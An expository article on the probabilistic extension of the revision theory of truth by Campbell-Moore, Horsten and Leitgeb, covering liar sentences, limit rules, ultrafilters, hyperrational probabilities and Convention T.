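# Probability for the revision theory of truth: the work of Catrin Campbell-Moore, Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb

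## The liar sentence, revision sequences and Leitgeb's frequencies

In philosophical logic, the revision theory of truth concerns the word "true" in languages that can refer to their own sentences. Such a language contains the liar, a sentence equivalent to "the liar is not true", and anyone who tries to decide whether the liar is true goes back and forth between yes and no. The revision theory allows this. One starts with a guess at which sentences are true, repeatedly corrects it by a fixed rule, and then looks at whether and how each sentence's status changes. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the idea independently and published it in 1982. The standard treatment is a 1993 book by Gupta and Nuel Belnap.

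Two papers in the same 2019 issue of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* extend the theory. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) turned the patterns into probabilities that measure how often each sentence is true during the revisions. Some of the infinitely many revision stages have no immediate predecessor, and in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, Campbell-Moore (2019) asked what those stages should take over from the ones before them. At the time of publication, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Leon Horsten were at the University of Bristol, and Hannes Leitgeb was at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich.

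The journal received both papers in 2016, the solo paper in July and the joint one in September, but the work goes back further. Leitgeb's *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008) connected probabilities with the revision theory, using only its finite stages, and in 2012 Leitgeb asked how to do the same for much longer sequences. By September 2014 Campbell-Moore and Horsten were speaking on the subject in Munich, at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's one-day workshop *Predicate Approaches to Modality* (2014). The programme lists Campbell-Moore's "Revision Semantics for Probabilities", followed immediately by Horsten's "Revision theories for untyped probability predicates". Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), which Leitgeb supervised, has a long chapter on the topic.

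### The liar and the revision rule

The formal setting is ordinary arithmetic with one added predicate, T, for "is true". Logicians assign a number to every sentence of the language, and by way of these numbers arithmetic can refer to sentences, including sentences that contain T. This makes T a type-free truth predicate, one that applies to sentences of its own language. Ideally it would obey the following biconditional for every sentence φ:

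φ is true if and only if φ.

The biconditional is harmless for "0 = 0" but contradictory for the liar. The liar is equivalent to "the liar is not true", so its biconditional amounts to "the liar is true if and only if the liar is not true". Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows more generally that, in a language like this one, no classical interpretation of T makes all the biconditionals true.

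The revision theory keeps the biconditionals but uses them as instructions for revising a guess at the extension of T, the set of sentences to which T applies. Each stage consists of one such guess, and everything in the language except T keeps its usual meaning throughout. Given the guess, every sentence is either true or false by the ordinary rules of logic. The revision rule is that a sentence is in the extension of T at the next stage exactly if it is true at the present one. So a sentence that becomes true at some stage enters the extension of T one stage later.

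Suppose the initial guess puts nothing in the extension of T. The liar's first four stages are then as follows.

| Stage | Is the liar in the extension of T? | Is the liar true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the liar's values form the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is its truth profile. If the initial guess had included the liar, the profile would have started with 0 and alternated in the same way.

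Revision also settles some sentences that look just as circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* works through three: A is "B is true or C is true", B is "A is true", and C is "A is not true". Whatever the initial guess, one of B and C is in the extension after one revision, and A is in it after two. From the third revision on, A and B are in and C is out, which matches informal reasoning about the three sentences. Most versions of the main rival approach, which goes back to Saul Kripke's work of 1975 and allows sentences to be neither true nor false, leave all three without a truth value. But revision does not settle the truth-teller, "this sentence is true", which keeps whatever value the initial guess gave it.

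### Stages after all the finite ones

We can put "it is true that" in front of "0 = 0" any number of times. If we start again from the empty guess, "it is true that 0 = 0" is false at stage 0 and true from stage 1 on. With n iterations, the sentence, written Tⁿ(0 = 0), becomes true at stage n and stays true. The sentence "every iteration of 'it is true that' applied to 0 = 0 is true" is therefore false at every finite stage. At stage 5, for example, it is false because the sixfold iteration is still false. Yet this sentence is not paradoxical, and intuitively it is plainly true. To make it true, the process needs a stage after all the finite ones.

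The ordinal numbers continue past the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first after all of those is ω·2, and the ordinals continue in this way without end. The numbers ω and ω·2 are limit ordinals, which have infinitely many predecessors but no immediate one. The revision rule does not apply at a limit stage, because there is no last guess to revise.

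All parties agree that a sentence keeps its status at a limit stage if it has settled, meaning that it has been in the extension of T, or out of it, from some earlier stage on. Every iteration Tⁿ(0 = 0) has settled in the extension before ω, so all of them are in it at ω. The iteration sentence is therefore true at ω, and it is in the extension of T from ω+1 on.

The disagreement is over sentences, such as the liar, that have not settled. Herzberger's rule excludes them all from the extension at limit stages. Under this rule, φ is in the extension at a limit stage µ if and only if there is a stage β < µ such that φ is in the extension at every stage α with β ≤ α < µ. (The formula in Campbell-Moore and colleagues has β < ω where it should have β < µ. The error matters from ω·2 on, because the iteration sentence enters the extension only at ω+1 and would drop out again at ω·2 under the misprinted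 rule.) *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) mentions a mirror image of Herzberger's rule, on which a sentence is true at a limit unless it has settled on being untrue, so the liar is true at limit stages.

At every limit, Gupta's rule of 1982 returns each unsettled sentence to the status it had in the initial guess. Belnap's rule, which Gupta and Belnap adopted in their book, allows either status to be chosen for an unsettled sentence, so a single initial guess gives rise to many revision sequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

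The choice of limit rule makes little difference to the liar itself, which goes back to alternating at ω+1 under each rule. Herzberger's rule makes it true at ω, as does Gupta's if the initial guess was empty, while Belnap's permits either value. The joint paper adopts no particular limit rule. However, these rules can fail to preserve general properties of the earlier stages. Under Herzberger's, neither the liar nor its negation is in the extension of T at ω, although exactly one of them was in it at every finite stage after the first. Campbell-Moore proposed that limit stages should preserve more general properties of the earlier stages (the "closed" ones) as well as settled verdicts on single sentences.

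### Convention T and the frequency of truth

The traditional theory classifies sentences only by whether their truth values settle. A sentence that is false at one stage in every hundred, forever, is therefore in the same class as the liar. The frequency with which each sentence is true would distinguish them, and Leitgeb's 2008 construction uses such frequencies.

Leitgeb had a second reason to want probabilities. No classical interpretation can give φ and "φ is true" the same truth value in every case, but it might still be possible to give them the same probability. This is the Probabilistic Convention T:

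Pr(φ) = Pr(φ is true), for every sentence φ.

Leitgeb presented the principle as being about rational degrees of belief. In the joint paper, the probabilities are instead semantic values, which stand in for the truth values that paradoxical sentences lack. On either reading, the principle fixes the liar's probability without appeal to revision. The liar is equivalent to "the liar is not true", so Pr(liar) = 1 − Pr(the liar is true). By Convention T, Pr(the liar is true) = Pr(liar). Hence Pr(liar) = 1 − Pr(liar), so the liar has probability 1/2.

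That argument assumes that some probability function satisfies Convention T for all sentences at once, and Leitgeb used the finite revision stages to show that one does. If f is the truth profile of φ, the frequency with which φ is true in the first n stages is

Freqₙ(φ) = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 1)] / n.

The liar's frequencies are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, which converge to 1/2. The frequencies also converge for a sentence that takes many stages to settle. For example, the thousandfold iteration T¹⁰⁰⁰(0 = 0) is false for a thousand stages, but its frequency for larger n is (n − 1000)/n, which converges to 1.

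The connection with Convention T follows from the revision rule. "φ is true" holds at stage k+1 exactly if φ holds at stage k, so the profile of "φ is true" is the profile of φ delayed by one stage. If we subtract one profile's sum over the first n stages from the other's, everything cancels except the last term of one and the first term of the other. The two frequencies therefore differ by at most 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so if the frequencies of φ converge, those of "φ is true" converge to the same number. Campbell-Moore also carried out this calculation in the thesis for blocks of stages beginning at a limit.

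But some frequencies do not converge. Campbell-Moore and colleagues give the example of a profile that switches value at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and every later power of 3. If it starts at 0 at stage 0, it is 1 at stages 1 and 2, 0 at stages 3 to 8, 1 at stages 9 to 26, and so on.

| First n stages | Number of 1s | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 27 | 20 | 0.741 |
| 81 | 20 | 0.247 |
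| 243 | 182 | 0.749 |
| 729 | 182 | 0.250 |

Each run is twice as long as everything before it. If the frequency is x just before a run of 1s, it is (x + 2)/3 just after, and a run of 0s reduces x to x/3. A frequency of 1/4 therefore becomes 3/4 after a run of 1s and returns to 1/4 after the next run of 0s. Whatever the starting frequency, it approaches 3/4 at the ends of the runs of 1s and 1/4 at the ends of the runs of 0s, so it has no limit.

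Some sentences do behave this way, and we can construct one using a condition that picks out the current stage. Starting from the empty guess, stage n is the only finite stage at which Tⁿ(0 = 0) is true and Tⁿ⁺¹(0 = 0) is false. So take the sentence "for every n, if Tⁿ(0 = 0) is true and Tⁿ⁺¹(0 = 0) is not, then any p with 3ᵖ ≤ n < 3ᵖ⁺¹ is even". From stage 1 on, it has the profile above. (At stage 0 it is trivially true, because no p satisfies 3ᵖ ≤ 0, but one stage makes no difference in the long run.) The joint paper's formula has n − 1 in place of n + 1, but then the condition is never met and the sentence is trivially true at every finite stage.

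Since a probability function has to give every sentence a value, Leitgeb replaced the ordinary limit with a Banach limit, a rule that assigns a number to every bounded sequence of real numbers, including those that do not converge. A Banach limit agrees with the ordinary limit wherever there is one, preserves sums and multiples, and never gives a negative value to a sequence without negative terms. It is also shift-invariant, so deleting the first term of a sequence does not change the result. Applying a Banach limit to the frequencies gives every sentence a probability. If φ and ψ are never true together, the frequency of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their frequencies, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Because the frequencies of φ and "φ is true" differ by a sequence that converges to 0, Convention T holds for every sentence.

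Using Banach limits introduces some arbitrariness, because there are many of them and they can disagree about sequences that do not converge. For the sentence with powers of 3, the value can be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, depending on the Banach limit chosen.

Leitgeb's probabilities are also only finitely additive, meaning that they add up for finitely many incompatible alternatives but not always for infinitely many. The iteration sentence is an example. Each Tⁿ(0 = 0) gets probability 1, and so does the conjunction of any finite number of them. A countably additive probability would have to give 1 to the statement that all of them are true. But if the initial guess is empty, that statement is false at every finite stage, so its frequency is always 0 and it gets probability 0. An initial guess that already puts all the iterations in the extension of T would raise this to 1, but the probability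 of an unproblematic sentence should hardly depend on the initial guess.

The problem also affects sentences that ought to get values other than 1. The conjunction of the iteration sentence and the liar is false at every finite stage, because the iteration sentence is, and from ω on it alternates exactly as the liar does. Its finite frequencies are all 0, so every Banach limit gives it 0, although its behaviour from ω on suggests 1/2. Extending n past ω doesn't help, because there are infinitely many stages up to ω and so no finite n to divide by.

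## Measuring how often a sentence is true by finite samples

Campbell-Moore and colleagues count how often a sentence is true within finite sets of stages, and then combine the results. The stages can come from anywhere in the revision sequence, not just the first n.

### Profiles and samples

Let κ be the length of the whole revision sequence. A truth profile f now covers every stage α < κ, and f(α) is 1 or 0 as before. Probabilities are assigned first to profiles, and a sentence has the probability of its profile, so two sentences that are true at the same stages have the same probability. Most profiles belong to no sentence, because the language has only countably many sentences, while infinitely many stages allow uncountably many profiles.

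The joint paper requires κ to be a limit ordinal but otherwise leaves the choice open. One option is ω₁, the first ordinal with uncountably many predecessors, on the grounds that the full behaviour of every sentence appears well before ω₁. Another is to use all the ordinals, but there are too many to form a set, so the construction would have to use proper classes. One can also let κ vary and accept only facts about the probabilities that hold for every sufficiently large κ.

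A sample is a finite, non-empty set X of stages below κ. The frequency of a profile f in X is

Freq(f, X) = (number of stages α in X with f(α) = 1) / (number of stages in X).

Under Herzberger's limit rule, with the empty guess as the starting point, the liar has frequency 2/5 in the sample {0, 1, 5, ω, ω+1}, because it is true only at 0 and ω. Its frequency is 1 in {0, 2, 4} and 0 in {1, 3, 5}. Samples can also include stages that Leitgeb's frequencies did not cover. For example, the conjunction of the iteration sentence and the liar is false at every finite stage but has frequency 1/2 in {3, ω, ω+1, ω+2}.

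A single sample shows little about how often a sentence is true. The probability of a sentence should be its frequency in enough samples, but "enough" is hard to define when there are infinitely many samples.

### What "enough" means

Campbell-Moore and colleagues use an ultrafilter, a rule that says of every collection of samples whether it counts as enough. It has to meet these conditions:

- The collection of all samples is enough, and the empty collection is not. Otherwise a frequency that occurs in no sample at all could become a probability.
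- If a collection is enough, so is every larger collection that includes it.
- If two collections are each enough, so is the collection of samples that they have in common. This prevents a sentence from having two probabilities. No sample gives the liar both frequency 1/2 and frequency 1/3, so the samples with 1/2 and the samples with 1/3 cannot both be enough.
- Of any collection and its complement, which consists of all the other samples, one is enough. Without this condition some sentences would have no probability.

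More familiar standards do not meet all of these conditions. "More than half" fails the condition on common members, since the samples that two majorities share can be a minority. "All but finitely many" fails only the condition on complements. For example, infinitely many samples have an even number of stages and infinitely many have an odd number, so neither collection would be enough.

An ultrafilter must contain either the set of samples with an odd number of stages or the set of samples with an even number, although nothing in the revision sequence gives a reason to prefer either. The choice slightly affects the liar's probability. No sentence is true at exactly half the stages of an odd-sized sample, so if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd-sized samples, the liar's probability can at best be very close to 1/2.

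### Real-valued probabilities

Defining φ's probability as r when its frequency is exactly r in enough samples is too strict. The definition works for "0 = 0", whose frequency is always 1, but not for "0 = 0 is true". If we start from the empty guess, that sentence is false at stage 0 and true at every later stage, so its frequency is (k − 1)/k in any sample of k stages that includes stage 0.

Suppose every stage lies in enough samples, a condition called fineness. "0 = 0 is true" could have the same frequency in enough samples only if enough samples had the same number of stages, say k. But for any k + 1 stages, each lies in enough samples, so by the condition on common members enough samples contain them all. Those samples have more than k stages, so the samples with exactly k stages are not enough, and no real number passes the test.

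The first remedy is to require approximation instead of equality. PrApprox(φ) = r if, for every positive whole number n, the frequency of φ differs from r by less than 1/n in enough samples. For "0 = 0 is true", the frequency (k − 1)/k differs from 1 by 1/k, where k is the number of stages in the sample. Whatever n is, enough samples have more than n stages, so the sentence's real-valued probability is 1.

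Campbell-Moore and colleagues derive the existence of PrApprox from the hyperrational construction, but a direct proof shows why, for each collection of samples, the ultrafilter must contain either it or its complement. We divide the samples into those where the frequency of φ is at most 1/2 and those where it is greater. One of these two collections is in the ultrafilter. We then halve the corresponding interval of frequencies, keep the half whose samples form a collection in the ultrafilter, and repeat. The intervals shrink to a single number r. For every n, one of them lies entirely within 1/n of r, so r meets the definition. No other number s does, because for large n no frequency is within 1/n of both r and s.

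PrApprox is also finitely additive, for the same reason as Leitgeb's probabilities.

### Hyperrational probabilities

The other remedy keeps exact equality and enlarges the number system. Campbell-Moore and colleagues took the method from *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011), which developed it for problems such as a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Here the stages correspond to the tickets.

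Hyperrational numbers are built from functions that assign a rational number to every sample. Two such functions F and G count as equal if F(X) = G(X) for enough samples X, and a hyperrational number is a class of functions that are equal in this sense. An ordinary rational number r corresponds to the function with the constant value r. One adds and multiplies hyperrationals sample by sample, and F is smaller than G if F(X) < G(X) for enough samples X. The ultrafilter condition on common members ensures that if F equals G and G equals H, then F equals H. The condition on complements ensures that any two hyperrationals are comparable, since either enough samples have F(X) < G(X), or enough have F(X) = G(X), or enough have F(X) > G(X).

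PrHyp(φ) is the hyperrational number given by the function that assigns to each sample the frequency of φ in it. If φ has frequency exactly r in enough samples, then PrHyp(φ) = r, as the obvious definition required. If this holds for no rational number r, PrHyp(φ) is a hyperrational number that is not rational.

Some of the new numbers are infinitesimal. Let ε be the number given by the function 1/k, where k is the number of stages in the sample. Since 1/k is positive in every sample, ε is greater than 0. If every stage lies in enough samples, then for every n, enough samples have more than n stages, so ε is less than 1/n. The sentence "0 = 0 is not true" has probability ε because it is true only at stage 0. The table gives frequencies in samples that contain stages 0 and 1, and these samples are enough under the same assumption.

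| Sentence | Where it is true | Frequency in k stages | PrApprox | PrHyp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "0 = 0" is true | everywhere but at 0 | (k − 1)/k | 1 | 1 − ε |
| It is true that "0 = 0" is true | everywhere but at 0 and 1 | (k − 2)/k | 1 | 1 − 2ε |
| "0 = 0" is not true | only at 0 | 1/k | 0 | ε |

Campbell-Moore and colleagues see some merit in the 0 in the last row. "0 = 0 is not true" ought to be false, and it seems right to ignore the one stage at which it is true. The sentence is true at that stage because the initial guess was empty. If the guess had included "0 = 0", the sentence would never be true, and both its probabilities would be 0.

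In each row PrApprox is the real number closest to PrHyp, which is called its standard part, and this holds generally. If PrApprox(φ) = r, then for every n enough samples have a frequency within 1/n of r. By the definition of order for hyperrationals, PrHyp(φ) is then within 1/n of r for every n, so the two differ by an infinitesimal at most. (If r is irrational, one makes the comparison with rational numbers on either side of it.)

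Infinitesimals let us condition on a sentence whose real-valued probability is 0. For example, the negation of the third sentence in the table is true only at stages 0 and 1, and the liar is true at one of these. Given that negation, the liar's hyperrational probability is ε/2ε = 1/2, whereas with PrApprox we would have to divide 0 by 0. Rounding such ratios to the nearest real number gives a Popper function, a type of conditional probability that Karl Popper introduced to allow conditioning on probability 0. In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2016) proved that every probability function of the hyperrational type is infinitesimally close to some Popper function, and vice versa. Anyone who distrusts infinitesimals can therefore use Popper functions for these conditional probabilities instead.

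Both PrApprox and PrHyp depend on the ultrafilter, and for some profiles a different ultrafilter makes more than an infinitesimal difference. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, discusses the same worry about lotteries on the natural numbers, to which Wenmackers and Horsten had replied that the differences are only infinitesimal. Let κ be ω, and take the sentence whose truth value switches at every power of 3. Among the samples that consist of the first 3ᵖ stages, those with odd p can count as enough under one ultrafilter, and those with even p under another. The sentence then has a real-valued probability of 3/4 under the first and 1/4 under the second. For longer sequences, the probability of the iteration sentence likewise depends on whether enough samples consist mainly of stages from ω on.

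### Adding up infinitely many probabilities

Like Leitgeb's probabilities, PrApprox is not countably additive, or σ-additive. Let κ be ω again, and let Sₙ be the sentence "Tⁿ(0 = 0), but not Tⁿ⁺¹(0 = 0)", which is true only at stage n. If every stage lies in enough samples, each Sₙ has real-valued probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of them. But "for some n, Sₙ" is true at every stage, so it has probability 1. When κ is ω₁, there are uncountably many stages, so σ-additivity does not require their probabilities to add up to 1. But by a theorem of Stanisław Ulam, no σ-additive probability defined for all profiles of length ω₁ gives each individual stage probability 0.

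Benci and colleagues find such cases troubling in probability theory generally. If events each have probability 0 but their union has probability 1, each seems impossible, yet one of them seems certain to happen. One can read 0 as "very unlikely", but then it is unclear how unlikely.

PrHyp gives each Sₙ the positive value ε, but it is not σ-additive in the usual sense either. The sums ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on have no limit, because if some number b is greater than all of them, so is b − ε. PrHyp instead has the property that Benci and colleagues, and Brickhill and Horsten, call perfect additivity. Suppose φ is true exactly when one of a family of incompatible alternatives is true. The family may be of any size, countable or not. In any sample, the frequency of φ is the sum of the frequencies of the alternatives, and only finitely many of these are nonzero because the sample is finite. PrHyp(φ)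 is the hyperrational number given by these sums. In the example, a sample of k stages gives k of the sentences Sₙ the frequency 1/k and the rest 0. The sum is 1 in every sample, so "for some n, Sₙ" has probability 1.

Campbell-Moore and colleagues wanted a principle of this kind because of quantified sentences. Philosophers often make do with finite additivity, and in many applications they need only finitely many possibilities. The revision theory, however, is about infinitely many stages. If probabilities are to serve as the meanings of sentences, there should also be a rule that connects the value of "some number has property F" with the values of "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on. (These instances can be true together, but one can replace each by "n is the smallest number that has F".)

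Under perfect additivity, the probabilities of a quantified sentence's instances do not by themselves determine the probability of that sentence. One also has to know how often the instances are true in each finite sample. For example, every Sₙ has probability ε, so "for some n, Sₙ" and "for some even n, Sₙ" both have infinitely many instances of probability ε. But the first sentence has probability 1, while the second has a lower probability because it is false at stage 1.

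### Probabilities as semantic values

Campbell-Moore and colleagues call these frequencies semantic probabilities because they come from the revision rule, and so from the biconditionals that govern the word "true", rather than from events in the world. A sentence needs no intermediate value if the facts of arithmetic settle whether it is true. Those facts do not settle whether the liar is true, and perhaps the best we can say about its truth is how often it is true during revision. Campbell-Moore and colleagues credit the spirit of this proposal to Peter Roeper and Hugues Leblanc.

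In the thesis, Campbell-Moore described semantic probability as closely related to theories of degrees of truth. In the usual degree theories, such as fuzzy logic, the degrees of two sentences determine the degree of their disjunction, but semantic probabilities do not work this way. Suppose the ultrafilter gives the liar probability 1/2. Its negation then has probability 1/2 as well. "The liar or the liar" has probability 1/2, but "the liar or not the liar" is true at every stage and has probability 1. Each disjunct has probability 1/2 in both cases, so no function of the disjuncts' values could give both results. Semantic probability lacks such a function but keeps classical logic, since every logical truth has probability 1.

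Semantic probabilities are different from degrees of belief, but accuracy arguments may connect them. James Joyce and others use these arguments to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 0.6 confident that a coin landed heads and 0.6 confident that it landed tails. Their squared distance from the truth is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, however the coin landed. Confidence of 0.5 in each would reduce this to 0.5 in either case, so their beliefs are needlessly inaccurate. Campbell-Moore and colleagues suggest, crediting an anonymous referee, that such arguments could measure distance from semantic probabilities instead of truth values. A method of Robert Williams would then require degrees of belief to be weighted averages of the possible semantic probabilities. Anyone who knew the semantic probabilities would have to adopt them as degrees of belief, and so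 be 1/2 confident in the liar.

This suggestion is not a worked-out theory. It assumes that closeness to semantic probability makes a belief about a paradoxical sentence a good one. For sentences like the one with powers of 3, that probability depends on the ultrafilter, and it is hard to see why a person's beliefs should depend on it too.

Semantic probability is very different from belief, as the coin example shows. "The coin lands heads" does not contain the word "true", so its truth value stays the same throughout the revision sequence. Its probability is therefore 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not, even before anyone has tossed it.

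### Belief without semantic probability

Campbell-Moore's thesis offers a different construction for beliefs. It starts from a set of possible worlds, which can differ on how the coin lands. At each world, the agent assigns weights to the worlds. Revision takes place at all worlds at once. The new probability of φ at a world is the total weight the agent there gives to the worlds where φ was true at the previous stage. With two equally weighted worlds, one for heads and one for tails, heads has probability 1/2 from the first revision on. Giving each agent separate weights also lets the construction represent what people believe about each other's beliefs.

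But the Probabilistic Convention T then fails. With only one world, the liar's probability at each stage is its truth value at the previous stage, so it alternates between 0 and 1. The probability of "The liar is true" also alternates, but always has the opposite value. If limit stages must preserve such relations between sentences, as Campbell-Moore's stronger limit rule requires, Convention T fails there too. A weaker rule, which uses generalized Banach limits, restores it at limit stages by giving both sentences probability 1/2, but the probabilities return to 0 and 1 at the next stage.

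In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) give axioms for rational degree of belief, which they contrast with the semantic probabilities of the 2019 paper. Their language has no truth predicate, but it has a symbol Pr for this degree of belief, which can apply to sentences containing Pr. Their first system, RKf, has axioms for finitely additive probability and a rule that anything provable has probability 1. Their second, RKσ, adds σ-additivity for quantified sentences.

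RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent. For some property, it proves of each number individually that the number has the property, but also proves that not all numbers have it. Its theorems therefore cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, which Cieśliński and colleagues consider almost as bad as a contradiction. This gives a reason, unrelated to frequencies, to do without σ-additivity for type-free belief. RKf avoids this problem because it has an interpretation in the ordinary numbers, which they found by revision. Starting from the empty guess, they collected the sentences that settle as true at the finite stages and extended them to a maximal consistent set. They gave the sentences in this set probability 1 and all others 0, so a person with these beliefs would never be unsure of anything.

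Even RKf rules out some popular principles about belief. One is a version of Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which the probability of φ, given that φ has probability a, is a. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L has a probability below 1". If "L has probability 1" had a positive probability, the principle would give L probability 1 conditional on that sentence. But L is false if it has probability 1, so "L has probability 1" must have probability 0. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of L, so L has probability 1. Since we have proved this, "L has probability 1" must also have probability 1, which is a contradiction.

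Regularity, the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1, leads to a contradiction in the same system. If L has probability 1, then by Regularity L is true, and so L does not have probability 1. Hence L has a probability below 1. But this is what L says, so we have proved L, and it must have probability 1. PrHyp can be regular without this contradiction because the language of the 2019 paper has a predicate for truth but none for PrHyp, and so contains no sentence like L about its own hyperrational probability.

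## Which collections of samples should count

The conditions on ultrafilters given so far do not determine the liar's probability. For any number r from 0 to 1, some ultrafilter gives the liar the real-valued probability r, even if every stage has to lie in enough samples. This is because we can add stages where the liar is true, or stages where it is false, to any finite set of stages until the liar's frequency is as close to r as we like. For example, the liar is true at two of the stages 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we add the sixteen even stages from 4 to 34, it is true at 18 of the 20 stages, a frequency of 9/10.

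If we want certain collections of samples to count as enough, a standard theorem gives us an ultrafilter that contains all of them, provided that any finite number of them have a sample in common. Here the collections are, for each stage, the samples that contain it, and for each n, the samples in which the liar's frequency is within 1/n of r. Padding provides a common sample for any finite number of these.

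Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore examine five conditions that one might impose on the ultrafilter: non-principality, fineness, stability, Banachness and the Grand Loop condition.

### Single samples and single stages

Non-principality excludes ultrafilters determined by a single sample X. Under such an ultrafilter, the probability of every sentence is its frequency in X. Campbell-Moore and colleagues state that X must then consist of a single stage, so that all probabilities are 0 or 1. This is a mistake, because X can be any sample. If X is {0, 1, 2}, the liar has probability 2/3. But their main objection still applies, because one finite sample can't show how often a sentence is true in an infinite sequence.

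Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb consider non-principality essential, but it excludes very little. Under some non-principal ultrafilters, the one-stage samples {0}, {2}, {4} and so on are enough samples. The liar has frequency 1 in each of them, and every sentence has frequency 0 or 1, so all probabilities are still 0 or 1.

Fineness, the condition that every stage lies in enough samples, also excludes these ultrafilters. It implies non-principality as well, because if a single sample X were enough by itself, a stage outside X would not lie in enough samples. Fineness is meant to make PrHyp regular, which here means that a sentence gets probability 0 only if it is false at every stage. If φ is true at stage β, it has a positive frequency in every sample that contains β. By fineness these samples are enough, so PrHyp(φ) is greater than 0.

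David Lewis's main reason for regularity is that a probability function should distinguish what is impossible from what is only infinitely improbable. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers endorse this reason in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2018). Fineness also gives all stages equal weight, since a sentence that is true at only one stage has probability ε whichever stage it is. Anyone who considers some stages better than others can add weights. Campbell-Moore and colleagues mention giving more weight to stages far from a limit, which would preserve regularity but not equal treatment.

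### Ignoring the early stages

Stability has the opposite motive, that early stages should not count because they still reflect the initial guess. An ultrafilter is stable at β if enough samples consist entirely of stages from β on. Two sentences with the same truth values from β on then have the same frequency in all those samples, and so exactly the same hyperrational probability. If the initial guess is empty, stability at stage 1 gives "0 = 0 is not true" probability 0, whereas fineness gives it ε. (The joint paper has the 0 for "0 = 0 is true", which is clearly a slip for the negation.) Starting the revision sequence at β would have the same effect.

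Stability doesn't determine the liar's probability either, because late stages serve for padding as well as early ones.

### Runs of consecutive stages

The padding works because the added stages are chosen for the truth value they give the liar. Banachness prevents this by requiring samples to consist of long runs. A run is a finite series of consecutive stages α, α+1, …, α+k−1. An ultrafilter is Banach if, for every n, enough samples consist entirely of runs of more than n stages. These runs can be in different parts of the sequence. For example, a sample might consist of the first hundred stages and the hundred stages from ω on.

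This condition let Campbell-Moore and colleagues answer the question Leitgeb posed in 2012, because it guarantees the Probabilistic Convention T for sequences of any length. As with Leitgeb's frequencies, "φ is true" has the value at each stage that φ had at the stage before, so their frequencies over k consecutive stages differ by at most 1/k.

If a sample consists of several runs, we merge any that overlap. The frequency in the whole sample is then the average of the frequencies in the runs, weighted by their lengths. If every run has more than n stages, the sample's frequencies of φ and "φ is true" differ by less than 1/n. For every n, enough samples have only runs this long, so PrApprox gives φ and "φ is true" the same value.

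The proof works for every limit rule, because a run can contain a limit stage only as its first member, and the calculation holds whichever truth value "φ is true" has at that stage.

For PrHyp, the same calculation shows that the two values differ by at most an infinitesimal. If the ultrafilter is also fine, they can't always be equal. For example, with an empty initial guess, "0 = 0" has probability 1 and "0 = 0 is true" has probability 1 − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. Exact equality would require ignoring the truth values at stage 0, which would violate regularity.

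The liar's real-valued probability is now 1/2, and Banachness also handles more complicated patterns. Let Q be a sentence equivalent to "Q and 'Q is true' are not both true". If the initial guess is empty, Q is true at stage 0. At stage 1, Q is in the extension of T but "Q is true" is not, so Q is true again. At stage 2, both are in the extension, so Q is false. At stage 3, Q is no longer in the extension, so it is true again, and the pattern 1, 1, 0 repeats. Under Herzberger's limit rule, the pattern restarts at every limit stage because neither Q nor "Q is true" has settled.

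In a run of k stages, every complete group of three contributes two 1s, and the one or two stages left over can move the frequency of 1s away from 2/3 by at most 2/(3k). In a run of 100 stages, for example, the value 1 occurs 66 or 67 times. Q therefore has real-valued probability 2/3 under a Banach ultrafilter. Without the Banach requirement, padding could give Q any value, as with the liar.

### Sentences that settle late

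Campbell-Moore and colleagues describe their result as a significant improvement on Leitgeb's 2008 result, because it secures both Convention T and "correct" probabilities for sentences that take a long time to settle. Their example is the iteration sentence, which is false at every finite stage and true from stage ω on. But Banachness does not guarantee the correct value, even when combined with fineness.

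Suppose a sample must contain ω and ω·5, and each of its runs must have at least 100 stages. We can take the 100 stages starting at each of these two points and add the first 19,800 finite stages. The iteration sentence is then true at 200 of the 20,000 stages, a frequency of 1%. With more finite stages we can make its frequency as small as we like, whatever finite list of stages the sample must contain and however long its runs must be. By the theorem on common samples, some fine Banach ultrafilter gives the iteration sentence a real-valued probability of 0. Convention T still holds, since "the iteration sentence is true" also gets 0.

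Stability at ω solves the problem for this sentence. Enough samples then lie entirely in the part of the sequence where it is true, so its probability is exactly 1. If we add Banachness, the conjunction of the iteration sentence and the liar gets probability 1/2. But a sentence that settles only at a later stage requires stability at that stage.

### The Grand Loop

Under Herzberger's rule, there is a stage by which every sentence that ever settles has done so. From some such stage on, the whole revision sequence repeats itself, a pattern philosophers of truth call the Grand Loop. The proof is short for a sequence of length ω₁.

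There are only countably many sentences, so every sentence that ever settles has done so by some stage below ω₁. We then continue until every sentence that never settles has been out of the extension of T at least once more, and we repeat this infinitely many times. Let ζ be the first stage after all these repetitions. Herzberger's rule excludes the unsettled sentences at ζ, so the extension of T at ζ consists of exactly the sentences that have settled in it. Repeating the construction from a later stage gives another stage with the same extension.

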